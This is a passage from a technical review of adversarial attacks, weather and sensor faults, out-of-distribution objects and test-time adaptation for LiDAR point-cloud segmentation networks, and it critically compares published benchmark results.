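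Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowered mIoU to 19.5%, while the white-box attack tested, a version of PGD, lowered it only to 38.3%. These results contradict the description in *LiDAR-SHIELD* of white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk. An attacker with full access can also run Square Attack, so the worst case under full access is an mIoU of 19.5% or lower.

Black-box attacks that beat white-box ones are a known warning sign of gradient masking. Here PGD's settings offer a simpler explanation, since LENet has no defence that would hide its gradients. Each of PGD's 40 steps was exactly one fortieth of the budget, so a value could reach the limit only if all 40 steps went in the same direction. If 30 steps raised it by 0.0075 each and ten lowered it by the same amount, the net change would be 0.15, half the budget. Square Attack uses the full budget nearly everywhere from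 the start. Running PGD with larger steps and several random starting points would show whether the gradients or the settings caused the result.

Mahima and colleagues had already reported a similar result in 2023, when a transfer attack that used no knowledge of MinkowskiNet did more damage to it than an attack that used its gradients. Their PGD attack on MinkowskiNet, with a budget of 0.09, gave a robustness score of 0.398. When they computed the changes on PointNet++ instead and gave the altered scans to MinkowskiNet, the score was 0.26.

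The table compares the result of each network's own gradients with the most damaging attack borrowed from any of the other five.

| | Own gradients | Best borrowed attack | Source of the borrowed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.600 | 0.920 | MinkowskiNet |
| PointNet++ | 0.477 | 0.924 | PointNet |
| PolarNet | 0.454 | 0.408 | PointNet |
| SPVCNN | 0.440 | 0.254 | PointNet |
| MinkowskiNet | 0.398 | 0.251 | PointNet |
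| Cylinder3D | 0.292 | 0.295 | PolarNet |

If each network is judged by its lower score, MinkowskiNet and SPVCNN replace Cylinder3D as the weakest against moved points. SPVCNN's advantage over MinkowskiNet also disappears. Mahima and colleagues attribute that advantage to SPVCNN's additional point branch.

One possible cause is that a voxel network's gradient does not account for the rounding of coordinates to cells, whereas PointNet has no cells. Another is that shifts of up to 9 cm along each axis roughen every surface in the scan, whichever network they were computed on. Testing random shifts of the same size would distinguish the two causes, but the study reports no such test, so ordinary noise may explain part of the borrowed attacks' success.

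Attacks transfer between segmentation networks much better than early work on classifiers suggested. In that work, shifts computed on one PointNet fooled PointNet++ 3.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues tested PointNet++ on 400 rooms whose colours they had altered to mislead ResGCN-28, and its accuracy was 39.0%, less than half its usual level. A second copy of PointNet++ with different weights scored 34.4% on rooms altered to mislead the first. However, the attack on ResGCN-28 transferred only after the researchers converted the values between the two networks' input ranges, so preprocessing can block an attack without making a network more robust.

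### SegPGD and the points that are already wrong

*SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a further weakness of ordinary PGD in segmentation, based on work with photographs. A segmentation network labels thousands of points, and raising the loss on a point it already mislabels gains the attacker nothing. This problem doesn't arise with a classifier, which gives only one answer, so raising the loss always brings the attacker closer to a mistake.

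Points that the network already misclassifies dominate the gradient. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. This is 0.1 for a correctly classified point with p = 0.9 and 0.99, about ten times as much, for a misclassified point with p = 0.01. PGD therefore mostly increases the loss on points that are already misclassified.

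SegPGD weights the two groups differently:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ_correct L_i + λ/N · Σ_wrong L_i, with λ = (t − 1) / 2T.

Here N is the number of points or pixels, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, the first step uses only correctly labelled points. At step 11, correctly labelled points have a weight of 0.75 and mislabelled points 0.25, and by step 20 the weights are 0.525 and 0.475. If the attack ignored mislabelled points throughout, some would drift back to their correct labels. The loss that Xu and colleagues used has this drawback, because it drops to zero for a point as soon as that point is mislabelled.

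On street photographs, SegPGD reduced the mIoU of an image network almost to zero in 100 steps, even though the network had been trained on attacked images to make it robust. *CosPGD* (2023) introduced an attack that weights each pixel smoothly by how well the network's probabilities match the true label. It reports an mIoU of 0.00 on an image network after ten steps, a score SegPGD did not reach in 100. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of image networks, treats CosPGD as the strongest attack for tasks that label every pixel. Mahima and colleagues and *LiDAR-SHIELD* both used PGD without this kind of weighting, so their networks may be less robust than their PGD scores suggest.

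### Scans generated to mislead

All of these attacks start from a real scan. In July 2026, Bouras and colleagues instead generated whole range images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic scan by removing the noise gradually over 50 steps. The model places the road, the cars and so on according to a map of labels.

For the first half of the process, the model runs normally and lays out the scene. From then on, the program adds a small push after each step:

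z ← z + s · g / ‖g‖.

Here z is the model's compressed version of the unfinished scan, g is the gradient of CENet's segmentation loss with respect to z, and s sets the length of the push. The result has no perturbation budget because there is no original scan to stay close to. For comparison, the researchers generated a clean version of each scan from the same noise and map, without the pushes.

With s = 6, the attack reduced CENet's mIoU on 1,024 generated scans by 46.8%, from 9.2% on clean generated scans to 4.9%. RangeNet++, which was not used to generate the scans, lost 40.1% of its clean score of 18.9%. On real scans at the same image width, CENet scores about 62% and RangeNet++ about 48%, so switching from real to generated scans lowered CENet's mIoU by more than 50 points even without the attack.

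Bouras and colleagues argue that a relative drop isolates the effect of the attack. It does separate the effect of the pushes from the quality of the generator, but a network that already performs poorly may be easier to degrade further, so the percentages may not apply to real scans. The figures for common classes are better evidence. CENet's IoU for cars fell from 42% to 6%, and RangeNet++'s fell from 69% to 31%.

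The generated attack also compares less well with SegPGD than the paper suggests. It highlights a SegPGD attack with a budget of 0.004, which transferred poorly. The same table includes a stronger one:

| | Drop on CENet | Drop on RangeNet++ | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean generated scans | – | – | 106.9 |
| Diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| SegPGD, budget 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
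| SegPGD, budget 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |

The last column compares statistics of the altered scans with those of real ones, and lower values mean more realistic scans. With a budget of 0.016, SegPGD did more damage to both networks and was about as realistic. At higher strengths, SegPGD and FGSM leave visible speckle in the image, while the diffusion attack produces smooth scenes. This smoothness might help the diffusion attack survive a filter, but the study did not test one.

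SegPGD's 91.6% is also relevant to the results for LENet. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, CENet lost only 28% of its mIoU under PGD with a limit on the total change. The two figures are not directly comparable because the budgets and scans differ, but they are consistent with the suspicion that the PGD attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD* was weak.

### Poisoned training data

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some training examples. The trained network works normally on scans without the trigger, so tests on clean scans do not reveal the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the network gives the output the attacker wanted, without the attacker having to alter the scan by trial and error.

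Published attacks on LiDAR training data target classifiers and detectors. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes an attack that hides vehicle-like clusters of points in a detector's training scans. Li (2026), in *Mirage*, presents a backdoor for detectors that changes only the point clouds and leaves every label correct, so checking the labels would not reveal it. The attacker needs no access to the detector and can choose the class it assigns to an object. Li demonstrates the backdoor on data and leaves open whether it would work with physical objects.

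In 2023, Mahima and colleagues described attacks on the training of LiDAR segmentation networks as an open problem. The lack of a known example is weak evidence that these networks are safe from such attacks. Researchers have planted backdoors in networks that segment photographs, and most LiDAR networks train on the same few public datasets, which many people download and redistribute.

### Which rankings hold

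Detectors that use voxels were more vulnerable to moved points than detectors that use pillars in one 2026 study, and less vulnerable in another. Pillars are cells as tall as the whole scene. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) tested two detectors of each type on nuScenes scans. When an attack moved points, the voxel detectors lost 66% and 39% of their average precision for cars, and the pillar detectors lost 20% and 10%. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, which used KITTI, a voxel detector lost 35% and a pillar detector lost 89% when points were moved by up to 10 cm.

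PointPillars, one of the oldest pillar detectors, was the most robust of four detectors in one study and by far the less robust of two in the other. The studies used different attacks, datasets and budgets, any of which could explain the reversal. LiDAttack, a black-box method, typically reduced the detectors' accuracy by less than 2.6% in the tests by Chandorkar and colleagues, but by about 25% in *LiDAR-SHIELD*. Regardless of the exact ranking, the two newest detectors were much more accurate on clean nuScenes scans than the older ones of the same type, but not consistently more robust.

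No study described here attacks range-image and voxel networks with the same budget on the same scans, so these studies can't show which family is more robust. Within the range-image family, LENet, CENet and FIDNet each kept 72% to 73% of their mIoU under the same PGD attack, which gives no reason to prefer any of them. PointNet's resistance to moved points may come from rescaling, and Cylinder3D ranks last only when each network is attacked using its own gradients alone.

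The ranking for added points is more stable, as long as the attacker can use the target network's gradients. Under attacks built on each network itself, PointNet did worst, followed by Cylinder3D, PolarNet and PointNet++, while SPVCNN and MinkowskiNet did much better. If each network is scored on the most damaging attack from any of the six sources, only SPVCNN and MinkowskiNet swap places. Their lowest scores, 0.84 and 0.83, are close to the 0.81 of PointNet++, so combining points without a maximum then gives only a small advantage. When only attacks built on other networks are counted, PointNet moves from last place to first, with a score of at least 0.98, perhaps again because of the rescaling, and Cylinder3D comes last at 0.50. These results come from six networks, one dataset and one way of adding points.

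## Bad weather, sensor faults, new cities and unknown objects

Input changes that a network handles badly can occur by chance as well as through an attack. Fog, a dirty sensor or an unfamiliar city produces scans unlike those in the training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. This shift cuts some networks' mIoU by more than half.

### How each fault changes the returns

In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated eight faults, each at three levels of severity, on the validation scans of SemanticKITTI, nuScenes and two other driving datasets.

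| Fault | Effect on the returns | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Droplets weaken real echoes and add their own | Physical model of both effects |
| Wet ground | Echoes from the ground weaken or vanish | Water 0.2 to 1.2 mm deep |
| Snow | Flakes block beams and add points in the air | Random flakes at three snowfall rates |
| Motion blur | Movement during the sweep distorts the scan | Random shift of every point, with a standard deviation of 20 to 30 cm on SemanticKITTI and 20 to 40 cm on nuScenes |
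| Missing beams | Dust or insects on the sensor block some beams | A quarter, half or three quarters of the beams deleted |
| Crosstalk | Pulses from another LiDAR register as echoes | 0.6% to 1% of points moved far away on SemanticKITTI, 3% to 12% on nuScenes |
| Incomplete echo | Dark paint returns too little light | 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles deleted |
| Cross-sensor | A different sensor has fewer beams | Some beams deleted, then half of the remaining points |

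Fog multiplies the strength of an echo from distance r by e^(−2αr), where α describes how quickly the light weakens. With α = 0.03 per metre, an echo keeps 55% of its strength at 10 m and 5% at 50 m. The droplets also reflect light back to the sensor. The fog simulation keeps whichever echo is stronger, so a point on a distant car can turn into a point in the air in front of it. Individual snowflakes have a similar effect.

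Wet ground mostly removes points. A film of water weakens the laser pulse, and if the remaining echo falls below the noise level, the scan has a hole where the road should be. Simulated motion blur shifts every point by a few decimetres, while crosstalk moves a few points much farther.

### Mean corruption error

Some faults are harder than others for every network, so a plain average of the scores would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Kong and colleagues therefore divide each network's error by that of a reference network, MinkowskiNet. For fault i at severity l,

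CE_i = Σ_l (1 − mIoU_{i,l}) / Σ_l (1 − mIoU_{i,l}^ref),

mCE = (CE_1 + … + CE_8) / 8.

A network with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 100% does as badly as MinkowskiNet on average, and lower is better. Under crosstalk on nuScenes, WaffleIron averages 33.1% mIoU and MinkowskiNet 26.6%, so WaffleIron's corruption error is 66.9/73.4 = 91%. This is better than MinkowskiNet's, although WaffleIron has lost more than half its clean accuracy. The resilience rate, which is the score under a fault divided by the clean score, shows this loss. For WaffleIron under crosstalk it is 33.1/76.1, or about 44%.

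### No family is best everywhere

Abou Haidar and colleagues used the same simulated scans in their September 2026 comparison. They say they retrained every network, but on nuScenes all eight fault scores for each of the five older networks match those in *Robo3D* after rounding. New training runs would not reproduce all 40 scores, so the scores almost certainly come from the 2023 models. The table therefore gives the 2023 clean scores for those five networks. Only the results for FRNet and HARP-NeXt are new. All values are percentages.

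| nuScenes | Clean | Fog | Snow | Motion blur | Missing beams | Crosstalk | Cross-sensor | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaffleIron | 76.1 | 56.1 | 49.6 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 33.1 | 44.0 | 106.7 |
| CENet | 73.3 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 24.8 | 112.8 |
| FRNet | 75.1 | 71.2 | 66.5 | 39.9 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 41.3 | 103.7 |
| MinkowskiNet | 75.8 | 53.6 | 40.4 | 73.4 | 68.5 | 26.6 | 51.0 | 100.0 |
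| Cylinder3D | 76.1 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 42.1 | 64.5 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 111.8 |
| SPVCNN | 74.4 | 59.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 65.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 106.7 |
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 34.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 39.6 | 105.7 |

Crosstalk lowers WaffleIron's score from 76.1% to 33.1% and MinkowskiNet's from 75.8% to 26.6%. (The 2026 paper reports the same 26.6% for MinkowskiNet but gives its clean score as 73.5%.) HARP-NeXt falls only from 77.1% to 67.3%. Under motion blur, however, MinkowskiNet does better than HARP-NeXt, scoring 73.4% against 34.9%. CENet does well in fog and snow but falls to 24.8% on the simulated sensor with fewer beams, probably because the deleted beams leave whole rows of its input image empty.

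Range-image networks seem to resist stray points better than voxel networks in these figures, but worse on SemanticKITTI, where MinkowskiNet keeps 58.3% under crosstalk while CENet falls to 45.4% and HARP-NeXt to 43.8%. The difference between datasets is clearest for GFNet, which combines a range image with a view from above. In the 2023 tests, its score fell from 76.8% to 66.8% on nuScenes but from 63.0% to 17.1% on SemanticKITTI, even though the simulation moved far fewer points there. The simulated crosstalk also changes the intensity of the moved points, and the datasets store intensity on different scales (0 to 1 in SemanticKITTI and 0 to 255 in nuScenes), so the same offset may be far more extreme on SemanticKITTI.

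Results under motion blur also reverse between the datasets. It barely affects MinkowskiNet on nuScenes but lowers its score to 32.9% on SemanticKITTI, although the shifts on nuScenes are as large or larger. Kong and colleagues also tested two sizes of SPVCNN on nuScenes under motion blur. The smaller scored 58.4% and the larger 74.6%. Such a wide gap within one design suggests that training settings or cell size matter more here than the network family. Kong and colleagues found that larger cells help segmentation networks against motion blur, since a small shift then rarely moves a point into another cell, while smaller cells help against fog, snow and crosstalk.

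On SemanticKITTI, KPConv and FRNet share the lowest mCE in the 2026 comparison, 99.5%. KPConv has the best score in snow (54.1%) and the worst under motion blur (25.7%). FRNet flattens the scan into a range image but keeps the points that share a pixel. Its result weakens the 2023 finding by Kong and colleagues that networks that flatten the scan are clearly less robust than the others.

Training made a larger difference than architecture. When Kong and colleagues trained MinkowskiNet on scans that mixed parts of different scenes, its mCE on SemanticKITTI fell from 100% to 86.0%, and its clean mIoU rose from 62.8% to 69.2%. Randomly varying the cell size and training on thinned scans lowered the mCE further, to 83.2%, but also lowered clean mIoU by about one point. The lowest mCE among the 22 networks they compared, each trained in its usual way, was 99.2%.

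### Random noise of unstated size

In the LVCA-Net paper of December 2025, Gong and colleagues deleted points in SemanticKITTI scans at random or added noise to the points, and reported much larger losses in mIoU.

| | Clean | Points deleted | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder3D | 62.1% | 14.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| SPVCNN | 62.3% | 11.7% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| MinkowskiNet | 62.3% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
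| LVCA-Net | 67.2% | 23.4% | 16.1% | 17.1% |

The paper gives neither the size of the noise nor the share of points deleted, so its figures are little help in judging how fragile the networks are. The *Robo3D* results, which include these settings, suggest that Gong and colleagues' changes were extreme. Cylinder3D still scored 52.5% after random shifts with a standard deviation of 20 to 30 cm, many times the ranging noise of the HDL-64E. It scored 46.2% in the cross-sensor test, which deletes about three quarters of the points on average. To reach 14.5%, Gong and colleagues must have deleted far more than that, or their program must treat deleted points differently, for example by counting them as errors.

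The results allow a comparison between the four networks, since all presumably received the same noise. LVCA-Net comes first in each test, but its lead under noise is only about four points, roughly the same as on clean scans.

### How well the simulations match real weather

Several simulated faults differ from the real ones in ways that could change the results. In real fog, the same droplets weaken the beam and reflect it, so both effects grow as the fog thickens. In *Robo3D*, the severity level sets only the reflection. The program draws α, which controls the weakening, at random from a list that includes zero, so a scan with "heavy" fog may have strong false echoes and no weakening.

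Real motion blur stretches or skews the whole scan smoothly. A car driving at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in a tenth of a second, but neighbouring points stay in nearly the right places relative to one another. The simulation moves each point independently, which roughens every surface. A network's score on this test therefore measures how well it handles jitter, and may not indicate how well it handles a sharp turn.

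Simulated dark paint also differs from the real effect. The simulation deletes points on vehicles at random, so a thin sample of the whole car usually remains, but Kong and colleagues show a real scan in which a black car returned almost nothing. The simulation also deletes the labels of the missing points, so the score covers only the points that remain.

The eight faults do not include falling rain. The closest is wet ground, which affects only points on the ground. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that they never combine faults, although a wet road, spray and a dirty sensor often occur together.

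The scoring also leaves out errors on the points that the simulation moves in fog, snow or crosstalk, because these points receive the label "ignored". The losses in the table therefore come entirely from the other points, which means that stray points damage the labels around them. But a network is not penalised for labelling a cloud of fog "car", although that error might make a vehicle brake hard. The scores in fog and snow are therefore probably too high as a measure of how well the networks would work for driving.

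### Streets in Paris

Real scans from another city avoid these problems. Abou Haidar and colleagues tested networks without further training on ParisLuco3D, a dataset recorded in Paris with a 32-beam HDL-32E, the same sensor model used for nuScenes. Some sequences contain real rain, with pedestrians under umbrellas and water covering parts of the road.

| | nuScenes | nuScenes to Paris | SemanticKITTI | SemanticKITTI to Paris |
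|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | 73.5% | 32.5% | 64.3% | 33.3% |
| SPVCNN | 72.6% | 32.1% | 65.3% | 31.5% |
| CENet | 73.3% | 31.6% | 62.6% | 2.9% |
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1% | 28.7% | 65.1% | 18.8% |
| FRNet | 75.1% | 28.5% | 66.0% | 3.4% |
| Cylinder3D | 76.1% | 17.1% | 63.2% | 25.5% |
| KPConv | – | 11.4% | 62.2% | 22.1% |

Even with the same sensor model, the best network lost more than half its score. MinkowskiNet's 32.5% is also well below its average of about 56% over the eight simulated faults on nuScenes. MinkowskiNet still scored 78.1% on cars and 83.5% on buildings and other structures, but only 51.7% on pedestrians and 0.4% on bicycles. Every network scored zero on trailers, perhaps only because the Paris scans contain hardly any. The test combines rain with a change of city, so it does not show how much each contributed.

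For the networks trained on SemanticKITTI, the sensor also changed, to an HDL-32E. This alters the input image of a range-image network. If the program keeps the SemanticKITTI settings, the image has 64 rows covering the 28 degrees from +3 to −25. The HDL-32E's beams are about 1.33 degrees apart, so only about 21 of them fall inside that range. About 43 rows stay empty, and objects appear as separate stripes. A voxel network uses coordinates in metres, so a car is still 4.5 m long and a kerb is still about 10 cm high, with fewer points on each. Accordingly, MinkowskiNet did as well in Paris after training on SemanticKITTI as after training on nuScenes, although the class lists differ and its score for people was much lower (20.5%).

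Sensor geometry alone probably doesn't explain scores of about 3%. CENet's IoU for road was 1.6% and FRNet's was 0.1%, both lower than labelling every point "road" would give. HARP-NeXt, which also uses a range image, scored 79.5% on road. *No Adaptation Without Observation* (Jiang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.0% for an FRNet trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on nuScenes, which involves the same change of sensor. The classes and city differ, but the tenfold gap between that score and 3% suggests that something in the Paris set-up made the scans almost unusable for CENet and FRNet.

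Differences in intensity values are another possible cause. Each sensor model converts echo strength to a number in its own way, so the same asphalt can have quite different values in two datasets. Abou Haidar and colleagues kept intensity as an input for the networks trained on nuScenes because the sensors match. They don't state whether they kept, rescaled or removed it for the networks trained on SemanticKITTI. Values on the wrong scale could disrupt a network that relies on intensity to recognise road. Repeating the test with networks trained without intensity would separate the effect of intensity from that of the empty rows.

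Abou Haidar and colleagues instead suggest that HARP-NeXt does better because it filters each channel separately and so adapts less closely to its training data, but they did not test this. Training and testing with the same sensor does not always help either, since KPConv and Cylinder3D both did better in Paris after training on SemanticKITTI. The researchers attribute this to SemanticKITTI's denser scans, which show more of each object's shape.

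### Objects that belong to no class

A new city mostly contains familiar kinds of objects, but a road can also contain things the network has no class for, such as a fallen branch or a mattress. An ordinary segmentation network has to give such an object one of its known labels, because softmax divides all the probability among them. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network labelled an armchair on the road as "road". *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that labelled a chair "other-vehicle" with high certainty. The first mistake is more dangerous, because a vehicle would at least avoid a chair labelled "other-vehicle".

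In open-set segmentation, a network can label a point "unknown" instead of assigning it to a known class. The training scans may contain unknown objects as unlabelled points, so the network can learn what some of them look like. Anomaly segmentation is stricter because the unknown objects used for testing must never appear in training.

For the STU dataset, Nekrasov and colleagues placed objects on quiet roads, with two people watching for traffic, and drove past them with a 128-beam LiDAR. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists buckets, chairs and surfboards among the objects. The dataset has 70 sequences with such objects, including two with debris found on public roads. The researchers checked that none of the objects appeared in SemanticKITTI or nuScenes.

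A typical object has fewer than 50 points in a scan of about 100,000, which makes false alarms the main difficulty. If a method finds 40 of 50 unknown points and wrongly flags 400 others, it has flagged 0.4% of the ordinary points, but only 9% of its alarms are correct. The usual score, average precision (AP), averages the share of correct alarms over all thresholds.

Nekrasov and colleagues took five methods for detecting unknown objects in photographs and adapted them to LiDAR. The simplest flags a point when its highest logit is low, and reached an AP of 0.95%. The best method, which trains three networks and flags the points on which they disagree, reached 5.17%. To find 95% of the unknown points, it would also have to flag 58% of the ordinary ones. Uncertainty was a poor signal because the networks were often confident about the wrong label.

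In April 2026, Li and colleagues reached 61.31%, nearly twelve times the best of those five. They trained their network on artificial unknown objects. Their program picks a patch of road, lays a smooth random pattern over it, raises the points where the pattern is highest and labels the largest resulting lump "unknown". The network has a second logit for every class, which training raises on unknown points, and the score for a point is

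S = W · log(Σ_all exp(s) / Σ_known exp(s)).

If the exponentials of the known logits add up to 62 and those of the extra logits add up to 6, the logarithm is 0.09. If those of the extra logits add up to 620 instead, it is 2.4. A small attention module produces the factor W, which corrects for class imbalance. Networks tend to assign lower confidence to rare classes such as bicycles, which might otherwise look unknown.

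Lumps on the road resemble the objects in STU, which also lie on the road, so part of the gain may come from the similarity between training and test data. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, criticise STU for its simple scenes, its few unknown objects and its sensor, which has twice as many beams as the one used to record most training data. They built three further test sets by inserting computer-modelled objects into real scans from sensors with 32, 40 and 64 beams. Their program keeps only the object points that the sensor's beams would hit, removes the points behind them and calculates their intensity from the material, angle and distance.

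Mosco and colleagues also use no artificial unknown objects in training. Their network, built on MinkowskiNet, learns a typical feature vector for each known class and pushes the features of known objects away from zero. At test time, the method flags a point if its features are small, or if they match no class well and the class probabilities are spread out. This approach avoids tuning the network to one kind of artificial object, but the network can still misclassify an unfamiliar object that closely resembles a known class.

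### Networks that adjust while driving

Labelling new scans for every city and sensor would be expensive. In test-time adaptation, a network instead keeps learning from the unlabelled scans it processes in use, treating its own predictions as labels. Jiang and colleagues published a version for LiDAR in June 2026 that keeps FRNet's weights fixed and updates only small added layers, which hold 0.72% of the adjustable weights.

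The updates rely most on places the sensor measured well. For each pixel of the range image, the method counts the returns at a consistent depth, lowers this count for distant pixels and multiplies it by a measure of how many neighbouring pixels are occupied. It also keeps a running average of each class's features and trains the added layers to give labels that agree with these averages, so that labels do not flicker from scan to scan.

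| | SemanticKITTI to nuScenes | nuScenes to SemanticKITTI | Time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.0% | 37.4% | – |
| Tent | 30.6% | 38.1% | 0.37 s |
| HGL | 34.5% | 45.1% | 0.55 s |
| Jiang and colleagues | 35.1% | 46.7% | 0.03 s |

Tent, an older method designed for images, makes a network more confident in its own predictions. It made the network worse in one direction. HGL, which was designed for 3D scans, gained nearly as much as the new method but took 18 times as long. Even the best result, 46.7%, is far below the 73.3% that FRNet scores on the SemanticKITTI test set after training on that dataset.

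Jiang and colleagues also report gains of about one point when training and test scans come from the same dataset. About half of that improvement appears with the added layers alone, which are first trained for ten rounds with human labels. The results across datasets are therefore better evidence for adaptation.

The method's updates can reinforce a confident mistake, such as labeling a well-measured armchair "road", because dense, consistent returns show that a surface is there but not that its label is right. Jiang and colleagues did not test the method in bad weather, with sensor faults or under attack. An attacker who could alter the incoming scans might also be able to steer the updates, and the damage would then continue after the altered scans ended.

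## Explanations of the weakness and their tests

An attacker can make a network mislabel much of a street by shifting points a few centimetres, while ordinary sensor noise of the same size does little harm. Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for this. Much of the evidence comes from photographs, and most tests on point clouds used single objects.

### Many small shifts that add up

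Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. If every input to a linear function changes by ε in the worst direction, the output changes by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The change in output therefore grows with n, even though each input changes by only ε. Even a model without hidden layers has the weakness. A logistic regression model they trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered with FGSM.

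The same reasoning gives the distance to a decision boundary. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits. If g changes at a steady rate, a shift δ changes it to

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g · δ.

The gap closes fastest when δ points directly against the gradient, and it then falls by ‖∇g‖ per unit of distance. The boundary therefore lies at

d = g / ‖∇g‖.

Suppose a road point has logits of 4 for road and 2 for sidewalk, so the gap g is 2. Its receptive field, the part of the scan that can affect its label, contains 500 points, and the gradient of the gap with respect to each point's position has a length of 0.5 per metre. A single point would have to move 4 m to close the gap. For all 500 together, the gradient has a length of 0.5 × √500 = 11.2 per metre, so the boundary is 2 / 11.2 = 0.18 m away. This distance is the square root of the summed squares of the points' displacements, and it is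 reached when each point moves only 8 mm. If every point moves 1 cm in the direction that reduces the gap fastest, the gap falls by 500 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.5, from 2 to −0.5, and the label changes to "sidewalk".

Shifts of 1 cm in random directions would mostly cancel and typically change the gap by about 0.06. Ranging noise of 3 cm along the beams would change it by about 0.2.

Experiments on point clouds confirm that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. In the attacks on indoor segmentation described earlier, random colour noise did far less harm than optimised changes of the same size. The assumption of a steady rate fits the results less well. If the gradient stayed the same as the input changed, one step would do nearly as much damage as ten, but Liu and colleagues fooled PointNet++ more than twice as often with ten steps as with one.

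Attacks that change very few points are a bigger problem for the linearity explanation. *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks* (Tan and Kotthaus, 2023) reports high success rates against popular networks after moving a single point. *Less Is More* (2025) describes an attack that succeeds every time with far fewer changes than attacks that move points throughout the cloud. The attack uses the Hessian, which records how the effect of one shift depends on the others, to help choose points. The Hessian of a linear function is zero, so it would not help with this choice. Linearity explains why coordinated shifts have so much more effect than noise, but something else must explain why changing a few points can be enough for an attack to succeed.

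### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature f as useful if it agrees with the label y, which is +1 or −1, on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

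Height above the road can help a network classify clean scans but mislead it under attack. Suppose a sidewalk (y = +1) is 12 cm higher than the road (y = −1), and the network uses the feature f = (h − 6 cm) / 6 cm, where h is a point's height. On a clean scan, y · f is 1 for every point. An attacker who can move points 5 cm up or down can reduce it to 1 − 5/6 = 0.17, so height still helps. If the attacker can move points 9 cm, it can fall to 1 − 9/6 = −0.5, and height then indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, so it does not discourage the use of height. In the comparison of six networks by Mahima and colleagues, moving points did the most damage to road, sidewalk and terrain, as this example would suggest.

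To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then trained a new network on the altered photographs labelled with those classes. The labels looked wrong to a person, so the new network could learn only from the alterations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The new network labelled 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the classes of ordinary images.

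Researchers disagree about how meaningful these patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained mainly fragile features, using one method with labels and three without. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the networks kept 31% of the accuracy they would have had with ordinary images, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest instead that many fragile features are small parts of patterns people also use, such as a cat's whiskers. Kerb height seems to be this second kind of feature, since it is easy to disturb but also distinguishes road from sidewalk.

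For point clouds, the evidence is less direct. If two networks learn the same fragile features, an attack on one should also work on the other. Liu and colleagues tested successful attacks on PointNet against PointNet++, using 16 easily distinguished classes. One-step attacks transferred 30.6% of the time and ten-step attacks 14.7%. In the opposite direction, the rates were 29.3% and 10.0%. The ten-step attacks were stronger but transferred less well, probably because their later steps exploited details of the network they were built on. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) reports much better transfer when the search concentrates on features that matter to several networks. The networks therefore seem to share some weaknesses, but each also has its own.

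### Which features LiDAR networks use

A saliency map scores each input by its contribution to the network's output. A single gradient can be misleading, for example at points hidden by max pooling. Integrated gradients, a common alternative, start from a baseline input x′ and average the gradient along the straight path to the real input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path,

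where F is the output to be explained. Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, used these scores to build counterfactuals, altered scenes in which the network no longer finds a chosen class. According to the paper's supplement, their Critical Traversal Attack starts with the single most salient point and adds the next 50 at a time until it succeeds or reaches a set limit.

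The attack sometimes succeeded by changing the colours of very few points. Moving points required large shifts on most of the networks, although the supplement shows a chair that PointNet++ no longer labelled correctly after changes too small to see. The networks were also more sensitive to green than to red, a difference that has little to do with the shape of a chair. This is good evidence that segmentation networks rely on fragile colour features, but it does not show that they rely on LiDAR intensity in the same way.

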